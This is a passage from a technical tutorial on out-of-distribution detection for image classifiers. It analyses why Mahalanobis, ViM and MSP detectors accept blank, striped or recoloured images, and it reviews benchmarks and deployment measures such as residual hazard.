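The Mahalanobis detector rejects feature vectors that are too far from every class mean, but not those that are too close to one. This matters more in high dimensions than one might expect.

If the features of each class followed a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, as the method assumes, the squared distance from an ID feature vector to its own class mean would be a sum of 768 squared standard normal values. Each squared value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39$. About 95% of ID images would have a squared distance below 833, and the detector would accept any image under that limit.

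Almost no ID image would have a squared distance under 570, which is five standard deviations below the average. The ID features form a thin shell around the class mean, and the detector also accepts feature vectors in the empty space inside the shell. A vector exactly at the mean would get the highest possible score, although no real photograph would produce that vector.

A blank image doesn't have to land exactly on a class mean, because a short feature vector can be enough. If we multiply a feature vector $h$ by a factor $s$, its squared distance to the mean of class $k$ becomes

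$$d_k(sh) = s^2\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h - 2s\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

Suppose $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ is 1,000, the middle term is zero and the last term is 400. The squared distance is then 1,400, and the detector rejects the image. Halving the length of $h$ reduces the squared distance to 250 + 400 = 650, and the detector accepts the image. A feature vector of zeros has a squared distance of 400, so the detector would accept that too.

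Müller and Hein used real features to test how feature length affects the Mahalanobis detector. They took the features that a pretrained SwinV2-B produced for NINCO photographs and multiplied them by different factors, leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector accepted 58.2% of the photographs without scaling, none when the features were twice as long, and all when they were about half as long or zero. Multiplying a vector by a positive factor doesn't change its direction, so length alone was enough to change the decision.

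Müller and Hein also found that, on most networks, noise images such as the unit tests can have fairly short feature vectors, while NINCO photographs often have longer ones than ID images. They suggest that images with little variation in colour activate the network weakly, which makes their feature vectors short.

This explanation is convincing for blank images in general, but it does not explain why ConvNeXt-B treats grey and orange images differently, since both have no variation. If length is the cause, grey images should have shorter feature vectors than monochrome ones. A tester can check this by plotting feature length at each step of the series from grey to colour. If the length stays the same while the decision changes, the explanation is wrong for this case.

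### What scaling the features fixes

Mahalanobis++, which scales all feature vectors to length one, reduces the number of failed tests on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B from four to zero. This supports the explanation that short feature vectors cause the failures but doesn't prove it, because the method also recalculates the class means and the covariance matrix. A cleaner experiment would keep the original means and covariance and scale only the features of the grey images to the average ID length. If the detector then rejected these images, the short length of their features would be the cause.

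The recalculated covariance could matter because the ordinary method assumes that all classes have the same spread. Müller and Hein tested this assumption by comparing each class's variance with the shared variance in random directions and averaging the squared relative differences. For the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, scaling lowers this average from 0.17 to 0.11, which means the typical difference falls from about 41% to about 33%.

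They also found that feature lengths on SwinV2-B vary much more, both within and between classes, than they would under a normal distribution. The shared covariance matrix therefore fits some classes badly, which also affects ID images. At the usual threshold, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance rejects ID images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ rejects them from 728. With a perfect fit, these errors would be spread evenly across the classes. If the test used all 50,000 validation images, 2,500 randomly chosen rejections would include images from about 918 classes. Counting the classes of the rejected ID images is a quick way to check the fit.

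Müller and Hein list the number of failed unit tests for 39 networks. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance passes every test on 4 of them, and Mahalanobis++ does so on 19. However, scaling hardly helps some networks:

| Network | Failures with Mahalanobis | Failures with Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 4 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, no pretraining | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B/16, pretrained | 6 | 3 |
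| DeiT3-B/16, no pretraining | 14 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1 |

Scaling lowers the variance score of the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining from 0.22 to 0.12, almost as low as the pretrained version's, but the model still fails 15 tests. A better fit to the method's assumptions therefore does not guarantee that a detector will reject simple patterns.

Feature length cannot be the cause of these 15 failures, because Mahalanobis++ removes it. Cosine similarity ignores length too, but it rejects all the black, white, grey, monochrome and Rademacher images on this network. The main difference between the two methods is the inverse covariance, which makes it the next suspect. To see its effect, the tester can split the squared distance into separate directions:

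$$d_k(x) = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_j^{\top}(h(x)-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is a direction in feature space and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training features around their class means in that direction. If a black image differs from the class means mainly in directions with a large variance, dividing by $\lambda_j$ makes the difference look small. The tester can check whether this explains the failure, without retraining the network, by setting all the $\lambda_j$ to the same value and seeing which tests the detector still fails.

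Feature length is also unlikely to be the cause of a failed test on the most successful vision transformers in the audit. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in these models vary little and do not correlate with the Mahalanobis score. They did not determine why the models' training recipe produces such regular features.

### Why ViM and softmax confidence fail differently

ViM's results on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B nearly match those of the Mahalanobis distance, and its formula has a similar gap. The ViM score is the energy minus a penalty for the leftover part of the features. An image with very weak features can have a low energy and still score well if its penalty is also small.

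ViM shifts the origin, which makes this easy to calculate. If the network has at least as many features as classes, all logits are normally zero at the shifted origin. With 1,000 classes, the energy there is $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. The residual is zero, so the ViM score is also about 6.9.

Training images usually score much lower. ViM chooses the constant $\alpha$ so that the average penalty on the training images equals their average maximum logit. Their average score is therefore

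$$\text{mean}\Big(\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)} - \max_k f_k(x)\Big) = \text{mean}\big(-\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)\big)$$

If the network gave every training image an MSP of 0.8, the average score would be 0.22. A point with no evidence for any class would score much higher.

This calculation shows that ViM can accept an image with almost no features, but it doesn't show that grey images produce such features. The tester can check this by recording the energy and the penalty separately for each accepted image. If both are unusually small, the explanation is probably right. On ViT-B-384, ViM accepts white images and rejects black ones, so comparing the energy and penalty for those images would be a good place to start.

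MSP does the opposite and rejects an image whose logits are all equal. This fits the results on ConvNeXt-B, where MSP rejects all the blank images that the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accept. MSP fails when one class stands out, even if not by much. For two of the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues use as examples, the threshold is an MSP of 38%. At that threshold, MSP would accept an image if one logit were 6.4 above the others and the others were all equal, even though the network would assign 62% of the probability to other classes.

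A theorem by Hein and colleagues may help explain such failures, but it cannot predict whether a particular striped image will pass. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. As almost any input to such a network is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the confidence in some class approaches 100%, so high confidence far from the training data is normal for these networks. Pixels, however, have a maximum value. A mid-grey image can only double in brightness before it becomes white, and a black image does not change at all. DeiT3 also isn't a pure ReLU network.

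### Horizontal and vertical stripes on DeiT3

The second example is DeiT3-B-224 without pretraining. With MSP, it accepts 57.5% of the 400 images with horizontal stripes but only 0.5% of the 400 with vertical stripes. The version with larger input images, described earlier, shows the same pattern, so the cause is not specific to one input size.

Both tests use the same method to choose the colours and number of stripes, so bright colours, sharp edges or many stripes cannot explain the gap on their own. The tests differ in stripe orientation, but resizing and cropping also give the network more and thinner stripes in the horizontal test. With the common procedure described earlier, an image of 500 by 375 pixels with ten horizontal stripes keeps about 8.8 of them, while one with ten vertical stripes keeps about 6.6.

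Before generating new images, the tester should calculate the FPR for each stripe count. An overall rate of 57.5% could mean that the detector accepts every image at three of the six counts and some at a fourth, or that it accepts about the same share at every count. In the first case, stripe thickness affects whether the detector accepts an image. Sorting the tricolour images by orientation can also help.

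The tester next runs the comparison with rotated square images described earlier. If the gap disappears, the difference in thickness or cropping caused it. If it remains, orientation matters, and the tester can rotate the stripes in steps of 15 degrees to find where the detector's decision changes.

The predicted classes could show what the network associates with the stripes. ImageNet-1K has a class for window shades, some of which have horizontal slats, and classes for seashores and lakeshores, which often show horizontal bands of sky, water and sand. If most of the accepted images with many thin stripes are labelled "window shade" and most of those with a few broad stripes are labelled "seashore", both resemblances may contribute to the failure. The tester could check the window shade hypothesis by blurring the edges of the stripes or interrupting them, but changing the colours would be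 more useful for checking the seashore hypothesis.

Changing the scoring method may not be enough for other networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining accepts 60.5% of the horizontal stripes with MSP and still accepts 27.5% with cosine similarity. The features of many striped images there seem to resemble those of a real class. On the pretrained version, by contrast, cosine similarity rejects all the grey images. The problem does not affect every classifier, since the pretrained ViT-B-384 accepts only 0.2% of the horizontal stripes with MSP.

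### Simplicity bias as a possible cause

A network may accept stripes because it has learned to recognise a class by a simple feature, such as parallel edges, and ignores the rest of the image. Dai and colleagues call this simplicity bias and consider it a reason detectors struggle with OOD objects that resemble ID objects.

The method divides an image's features into several groups, called slots, which ideally correspond to different objects or parts. The network predicts a class for each slot, and the detector compares the combination of predicted classes with those found in the training images. It uses one of three scores, depending on whether the slots all agree, form a familiar combination of classes or form a new one. 54.9% of ID test images have a familiar combination of several classes, while 67.9% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist have a new combination.

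In one example, a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean, an ordinary network is 52.9% confident in its prediction, while the slot-based network is only 20.8% confident. A single picture illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for a general bias. The benchmark results are more substantial, with the method improving AUROC over OODD, another detector, by 2.13 percentage points on a supervised vision transformer and by 0.71 points on DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. These gains measure the effect of the whole method on photographs, so they do not show that simplicity bias causes failures on synthetic patterns.

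The method may not help much with blank images either. A uniform grey image contains no objects whose combination could look unusual. If all the slots predict the same class, the score is the product of two confidence values, so it again depends on how confident the network is. Running the unit tests on this detector would show whether the slots do predict the same class.

A tester can look for a simple cue without this method by taking an accepted image of ten stripes and replacing the stripes one by one with the image's average colour. If the network makes the same prediction just as confidently with only two stripes left, it relies on a very simple feature. If its confidence drops as soon as one stripe is replaced, the complete pattern seems to matter.

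### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that failures like these have a more basic cause. Feature-based methods measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and logit-based methods measure how uncertain the network is about the label, but neither measures whether the image is OOD. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs can have low confidence on an ID photograph that could show either animal and high confidence on a photograph of an airplane.

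Training does not require a classifier to learn features beyond those it needs for its own classes. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and testing it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, but dogs share most of them.

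Li and colleagues then took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and, for each one, trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID photographs from those of a particular OOD set. Unlike an ordinary detector, this "oracle" learns from the OOD images themselves, yet it still could not clearly separate the more difficult sets. This suggests that the features lack some of the necessary information. Li and colleagues go further and call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

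Another experiment showed that the features can contain useful information that the detector doesn't use. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the most informative directions for a given OOD set, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made the detector worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what OOD images to expect cannot choose the right directions in advance.

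The causes that these two experiments separate can also explain a failed unit test. Cosine similarity rejects every grey image on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, so the features contain enough information to detect them. The Mahalanobis distance misses grey images because it places them close to the class means. This supports the claim that distance and being OOD are different things, but changing the score can fix the error. If the stripes on DeiT3 overlap with a real class in feature space, a new score may not fix that failure.

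A tester can use the oracle for the same purpose by training a linear classifier on the features of ID photographs and half of the striped images, then testing it on the other half and on new ID photographs. If the classifier separates the striped images from the photographs well, a better scoring method could reject the stripes. The two halves should contain different stripe counts, because the classifier might otherwise only recognise near-copies of its training images. Success on black frames would show very little, because they are almost identical.

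Li and colleagues also argue that larger networks, combined feature and logit scores, and training on extra OOD images do not solve the basic problem. The early experiment with smoothed noise is consistent with their point about extra images, since the network learned to reject that noise but did no better on photographs.

Müller and Hein's results, published at the same conference in 2025, limit what a practitioner should conclude from this critique. Mahalanobis++ still measures distance instead of directly measuring whether an image is OOD, but on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B it removes all four failures and lowers the FPR on NINCO from 48.7% to 28.8%. An imperfect measure can therefore become much more useful without any change to the network, although this one still accepts more than a quarter of NINCO's difficult photographs as in-distribution.

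### Rerunning all the tests after a fix

A fix for one failure can cause others. Mahalanobis++ works very well on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B but fails 15 of the 17 tests on the DeiT3-B/16 without pretraining. A tester who replaced MSP with Mahalanobis++ on the DeiT3-B/16 to fix the stripe problem could miss most of these failures by checking only the horizontal stripes.

The tester should therefore set a new threshold with the original ID images, rerun the 17 tests and NINCO, and compare the results for each test and class. The images from the diagnosis, such as the series from grey to colour and the rotated stripes, should become permanent tests. But if the tester used them to choose the fix, passing them only shows that the known failure has not returned. The held-out patterns are a better check of whether the fix generalizes.

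## Changing one property of a realistic image

A detector that rejects black frames, stripes and noise may still accept a photograph in which one small thing is wrong. The next tests therefore start from a realistic image and change a single property, such as the colour of a mark or the style of the picture. There are two kinds of change. A semantic shift changes the object shown, for example from a dog to a fur seal. A covariate shift changes how the image looks but keeps its correct label, as when a drawing of a dog replaces a photograph of one.

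### Editing, generating and sorting

A tester can edit photographs, have a model generate new images, or sort existing images by how they differ from the training data.

| Approach | Control | Realism | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a photograph | High, because each copy has an original to compare it with | High outside the edited area | Visible edges, lost texture, hidden ID objects |
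| Generating an image | Medium, because the prompt sets the object and style but the model fills in the rest | Varies with the model | Wrong objects, stray ID objects, traces of the generator |
| Sorting existing images | Low, because the groups may differ in several ways | Full | Errors in the measure used for sorting |

Editing gives the clearest answer because the tester can compare each image's scores before and after the edit. Suppose a detector accepts 50 of 200 OOD photographs before an edit and 75 afterwards, with 35 changing from rejected to accepted and 10 changing from accepted to rejected. The edit clearly matters, because a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries if the edit made no difference.

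However, the edit can leave traces. Recolouring a red object black by subtracting a constant from the red channel makes some pixel values negative. The program sets these to zero, which flattens the texture. A useful control is a sham edit that uses the same program to recolour the object a slightly different red. If the score changes as much, the detector is responding to the editing and not to the new colour.

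Generated images can show combinations that are hard to photograph. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They produced one set of images that look like ID data but show something else, and another set that look different but keep the ID content. Methods with excellent results on the usual benchmarks did noticeably worse on these images. Later work replaced the GAN with text-to-image models, which let the tester choose the object and the style separately. Someone still has to check the images for ID objects, since the model can add one even when the prompt describes an unfamiliar object.

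### Coloured ink on photographs of skin

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined sorting and editing to study the effect of colour. Their main classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Some photographs in ISIC, the public collection they used, also contain ink marks or colour charts, which they call artefacts. They trained the classifier on about 25,000 images without artefacts and tested whether detectors would reject images with them. The images with artefacts still show a lesion, so they are ID under the definition used so far, but Anthony and colleagues count them as OOD.

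In all, the team labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images from public datasets by colour. They called a colour similar if it was close to the average colour of the lesions, which is (176, 116, 77) on a scale from 0 to 255. The average red chart, for example, is (222, 52, 57), so its distance from the lesion colour is

$$\sqrt{46^2 + 64^2 + 20^2} = 81.3$$

With a limit of 90, red, orange and yellow charts count as similar, and green, blue, grey and black ones as dissimilar.

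Most detectors found the artefacts more easily when their colour was close to that of the lesion, although researchers usually expect OOD images to be harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts and often overlooked a person in a black gorilla suit.

In the study's best-known result, the Mahalanobis distance has a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink than on black ink. This is most likely a relative increase, since the study uses "pp" when it reports average gaps in percentage points. The AUROC on red ink is 77.0%, so a relative increase of 31.5% puts black ink at about 58.5%, a gap of about 18 points. A gap of 31.5 points would put black ink at 45.5%, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC on green, purple and black ink combined is 63.6%, about 13 points lower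 than on red ink.

Even this smaller gap is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 images with red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple, 839 for black and 22 for green. With 22 images, an AUROC of 77% has a standard error of roughly four to six percentage points. The paper reports a highly significant difference between red and green ink across 25 trained networks, but all 25 were tested on the same few photographs. The result therefore does not depend on one training run, but it might not hold for another 22 photographs with red ink.

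### Swapping the colours

Red ink might also be easier to detect for reasons unrelated to colour, for example if doctors used it for larger marks. The colour charts allow a better test because there are more of them and Anthony and colleagues could recolour them. They used single-colour charts that cover less than 10% of the image, 947 in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones. Detectors easily find charts larger than this, whatever their colour.

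The program recolours a chart by shifting the average of each channel to a new value while keeping the differences between pixels. The team turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the other charts the average lesion colour. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8% on the first group and rose from 95.4% to 96.1% on the second. Both changes are in the expected direction, and the photographs are otherwise the same. However, the changes are much smaller than the gap for ink, so colour may explain only part of that gap.

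In a further experiment, the team changed the training images instead of the artefact. They trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright. They then added a square of varying brightness, covering 1% of the image, and measured how well the Mahalanobis distance detected it. The AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the team darkened the heart in every image and trained new classifiers, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

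This reversal is the strongest evidence in the study. If bright squares were easier to detect just because they are bright, they should have remained easier after the hearts became dark. A tester can use the same design to find out whether a failure comes from the test image alone or from its relation to what the classifier has learned.

The evidence from industrial photographs is weaker. On metal nuts with ink marks, KNN has an AUROC of 71.0% for the similar colour and 36.9% for the dissimilar one, but there are only eight images of each. The two colours, blue and black, are also almost equally far from the average colour of the nuts, at 40.9 and 45.1. Both would count as similar under the limit of 90 used for skin. The supplement is also inconsistent, with blue labelled as the similar colour in one table and black in another.

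### Which methods the colour affects

The team tested 40 methods with 3,795 combinations of settings on seven benchmarks. The table shows results for five of them on the ink images. (Anthony and colleagues call MSP "MCP", and their feature-based methods can read any layer of the network, not just the one before the final outputs.)

| Method | AUROC, red ink | AUROC, other inks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
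| Feature norm | 75.1% | 52.9% | 22.2 |
| KNN | 85.7% | 70.1% | 15.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 13.3 |
| MSP | 69.8% | 68.7% | 1.1 |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 0.8 |

Feature norm uses only the length of the feature vector. The average gap over the real ink and chart images is 7.1 points for the 17 feature-based methods and 1.5 points for the 13 methods classified in the study as confidence-based, which include MSP and ViM.

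A detector with a small gap can still perform poorly. On charts in dissimilar colours, MSP has an AUROC of only 55.4%, while Mahalanobis distance, which is more strongly affected, reaches 95.4%. A small gap on ink also does not guarantee a small one elsewhere. ViM's AUROC on the red, orange and yellow charts falls from 65.2% to 56.8% when they are made black.

At a threshold that accepts 80% of ID images, KNN's FPR is 24% on photographs with red ink and 57% on those with other inks. A user who tested only red ink would greatly underestimate how many marked images KNN accepts.

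Anthony and colleagues single out DDPM-MSE as the one exception across their three skin benchmarks. This method adds noise to an image, rebuilds it with a diffusion model and measures the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. But it takes almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of layer also matters. For each type of artefact, the team reported the layer or setting with the best result, but someone who does not know which artefacts to expect cannot choose this way. At some layers of the ResNet18, the Mahalanobis distance detects red ink no more easily than purple or black, so a test that shows no colour effect at one layer does not rule one out at another.

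### Why an unusual colour can count for so little

The proposed explanation is that the inverse covariance gives little weight to differences in directions where the training features vary widely. The same effect was already suspected for black images on the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining. If a colour change moves the features by six units in one direction, it adds 36 to the squared distance when the variance in that direction is 1, but only 1 when the variance is 36.

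To check whether colour changes fall in directions with a large variance, the team split the features of a ResNet18 into separate directions $v_k$. For each one, they calculated how well the position along it separates similar from dissimilar artefacts:

$$I_k = \max(\text{AUC}_k,\ 1 - \text{AUC}_k)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the direction contains no information about the difference between the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. At the layer they examined, $I_k$ rises with the variance (rank correlation 0.47). This supports the explanation, but the correlation is moderate and comes from a single layer. KNN has a larger gap than the Mahalanobis distance even though it doesn't divide by the variance. If training images spread widely along a direction, some may also be close neighbours of images with unusual colours, but the team did not test this.

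Removing the suspicious directions is a more direct test and also a possible remedy. The team took the five directions with the highest $I_k$, collected them as the columns of a matrix $U$ and removed them from every feature vector:

$$h_{\perp}(x) = (I - UU^{\top})\,h(x)$$

They chose the directions using the colour charts and then tested the detector on ink, so the ink images had no influence on the choice. The table compares this projection with colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images.

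| Change | Mahalanobis AUROC, red ink | Mahalanobis AUROC, other inks | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 63.6% | – |
| Light colour jitter | 85.6% | 70.9% | −0.1 points |
| Heavy colour jitter | 87.3% | 75.2% | −5.5 points |
| Projection | 77.5% | 75.8% | None |

The projection almost closes the gap. Light jitter leaves the gap slightly wider but improves both results with almost no loss of accuracy, so someone who wants to detect as many marks as possible might prefer it, at least with this method. With MSP, however, light jitter lowers the AUROC on red ink from 69.8% to 63.5%.

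The projection can make detection worse. Removing ten directions instead of five lowers the AUROC on red ink to 53.7%, and removing 20 makes the detector no better than guessing. With XOOD-M, another feature-based method, removing even five directions reduces the AUROC on red ink from 80.8% to 68.5%. The projection also needs example images with artefacts of different colours, so it can only fix a weakness that the tester has already found.

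### Grading shifts from small to large

Colour distance is easy to calculate, but most differences between photographs are harder to measure. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no natural point at which an image becomes OOD, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, therefore sorts images from ImageNet-21K into levels of semantic and covariate shift, which they grade separately using CLIP.

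CLIP represents texts and images in the same space, so the team could use short texts to learn how to separate an image's object from its style. They compared texts that differed only in the object with texts that differed only in the style, and trained a rotation of the space that puts the object in the first half of the feature vector and the style in the second. For each test image, they then measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in each half. They divided each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 groups.

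They tested the methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, counting every group as OOD. The AUROC of MSP rises by about 5.6 percentage points per semantic level and falls by about 2 points per covariate level. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rises by 3.5 points per semantic level and falls by 2 points per covariate level. Unfamiliar objects are thus easier to detect when they differ more from familiar ones, and somewhat harder to detect when they appear in an unfamiliar style.

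The first result is partly built into the benchmark. The lowest semantic levels contain images that closely resemble ID classes, and the team gives "African bush elephant" and "African elephant" as an example of labels that are too similar. When a detector accepts such an elephant as ID, the benchmark counts a mistake, although the detector may be right. The ID contamination described earlier is concentrated in these lowest levels, where it lowers the AUROC and makes the rise look steeper.

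ImageNet-21K contains few unusual styles, so Long and colleagues generated a second dataset, Syn-IS. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with style descriptions, such as "papercut", and used them as prompts for SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. On these images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rises by 2.7 points per semantic level and 2.9 points per covariate level. A strong enough style therefore makes an image easier to reject, whereas the milder differences in ImageNet-21K made images harder to reject.

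Semantic and covariate levels are not equal steps on a common scale, so 2.9 against 2.7 does not prove that style matters more than content. The team also assigned the levels to the prompts before generating the images, so an image would end up in the wrong group if the generator ignored part of its prompt. Editing has an advantage here because a tester can measure the actual change in the finished image.

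### Unfamiliar objects in a familiar style

The opposite approach keeps the style as constant as possible and changes only the object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K. They argue that datasets from other sources, including NINCO, may differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to the objects, and that a detector can use these differences to score better.

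To avoid ID objects, the team removed every class that contains an ImageNet-1K class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways, so the dataset has no counterpart to NINCO's fur seals and salamanders. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and six hours checking the images. The dataset is a poor choice for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because their training data may include the same images.

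The table shows AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. In the third column, they are black-and-white drawings of ImageNet-1K classes, and the OOD images are the photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

| Method | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Drawings against ImageNet-OOD |
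|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ViM is 4.3 points better than MSP on OpenImage-O, but this advantage disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where the best method, cosine similarity, is only 0.9 points ahead of MSP. Differences in style may have helped ViM on OpenImage-O, although the two datasets also contain different objects.

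In the last column, ViM's AUROC of 31.8% means that it gives the photograph of an unfamiliar object a higher score than the drawing of a familiar one in about 68% of pairs. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer methods respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Long and colleagues call semantic shift the main influence. The two findings are compatible because Long and colleagues varied the style of images they counted as OOD, whereas the drawings here show ID objects in a style that is far from most of ImageNet.

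A photograph of an ostrich shows the same problem. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all gave the original a higher score than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence in a zoomed-in version, but ViM scored that version higher than only 61.6% of the OOD images. Any tester can repeat this edit on a few hundred ID photographs to see how many the detector begins to reject.

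Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any classes that could separate ID from OOD images, so the AUROC should be about 50%, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors tended to reject blurred images and accept noisy ones, so simple image statistics were enough to affect the scores. Repeating a test on an untrained network is an easy control. If the AUROC is far from 50% there too, a good result on the trained network may have little to do with what that network learned.

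### Should a detector reject a familiar object in an unfamiliar style?

The definition of OOD determines which results count as failures. Under the definition behind NINCO and the unit tests, a drawing of a dog is ID, and rejecting it is a mistake. Yang and colleagues call this goal new-class detection. Other researchers prefer failure detection, in which the detector should reject any image that the classifier gets wrong, including an ordinary photograph of a dog that the classifier labels as a wolf. Anthony and colleagues count images with certain artefacts as OOD, even if the classifier labels them correctly.

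Suppose a classifier is right about 74 of 100 photographs of skin lesions with ink marks. Anthony and colleagues report a similar accuracy of 74.3% for their OOD images, compared with 90.8% for ID images. Suppose also that a detector rejects 20 of the 26 photographs that the classifier gets wrong and 20 of the 74 that it gets right.

| What the detector should reject | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Total errors |
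|---|---|---|---|
| Only unfamiliar objects | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Images the classifier gets wrong | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| All images with ink | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A detector that rejected all 100 photographs would make 100 errors under the first rule, 74 under the second and none under the third.

The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of methods. On ordinary photographs and ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit is 0.7 points better than MSP at new-class detection but 2.8 points worse at failure detection. Yang and colleagues traced this to ID photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The maximum logit gives these photographs higher scores, which helps in new-class detection and hurts in failure detection, while the two methods rank the unfamiliar objects almost identically. On the drawings, changing the rule raises the AUROC of MSP from 46.4% to 76.8%, although the images and scores stay the same.

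The main argument for the first rule is that a classifier should learn to cope with new styles. If it correctly recognises a dog in a drawing, rejecting the image discards a useful answer. The rule also fixes which images a detector should reject, so testers can use the same dataset for every network. Under failure detection, retraining the classifier changes which images the detector should reject, and the result depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the detector's quality.

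Anthony and colleagues counter that some covariate shifts hide or distort the evidence needed for a diagnosis, so a correct label may be a coincidence that a doctor should not rely on. Their results give this some support, since the classifier's accuracy falls by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink. But rejecting every marked image would also discard many correct diagnoses, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed boundary between a harmless change and one that makes the task impossible.

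*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces an even broader benchmark, with five kinds of shift: new classes, images altered to deceive the classifier, generated images, corrupted images and images with objects from several classes. The methods it evaluates detect new classes well but give inconsistent results on the other four kinds. Under the first rule, this inconsistency would not necessarily be a weakness, because images of those four kinds can still show familiar objects.

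No single rule for accepting or rejecting images suits every covariate shift, so the tester can first measure the classifier's accuracy on the changed images. If accuracy stays at 90%, there is little reason to reject them, but if it falls to 60%, accepting them as ordinary ID images is hard to defend under any definition of OOD. The tester should report the share of changed ID images that the detector rejects separately from the FPR, so that readers who prefer another rule can still use the results.

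Tests that start from OOD photographs avoid most of this dispute. ImageNet-1K has no fur seal class, so every label an ImageNet-1K classifier could give a fur seal is wrong, whether the image is a photograph, a drawing or a black-and-white copy. If the detector rejects the original photograph but accepts the drawing, accepting the drawing is a mistake under both new-class detection and failure detection.

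## Using the results for a deployed system

An operator can conclude from a failed unit test that the system will accept and label images of that kind. This conclusion applies to the tested combination of network, scoring method, threshold and preprocessing. The test does not measure how often such images will arrive or how much harm a wrong label would do, so a failure should block a release only if the system's camera could produce similar images.

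A pass supports fewer conclusions than a failure. If a detector rejects all 400 images in a varied test, its actual false acceptance rate for that recipe is probably below 1%, but it may still accept other patterns or most unfamiliar photographs, as KNN does on NINCO. It may also accept images of familiar objects that the classifier mislabels. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that, where safety is the goal, developers should judge a detector by the classifier errors it catches.

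*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures of this kind for a monitor on a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor stops, the residual hazard is the share it misses, and the availability cost is the share of safe images it wrongly rejects.

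Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images, of which 20 are OOD. It labels 900 of the 980 ID images correctly and 80 incorrectly. A detector rejects all 20 OOD images, 10 of the 80 incorrectly labelled ID images and 39 of the 900 correctly labelled ones. The detector's FPR is 0%, but it stops only 30 of the 100 wrong labels, so the residual hazard is 70%. The availability cost is 39 out of 900, or 4.3%.

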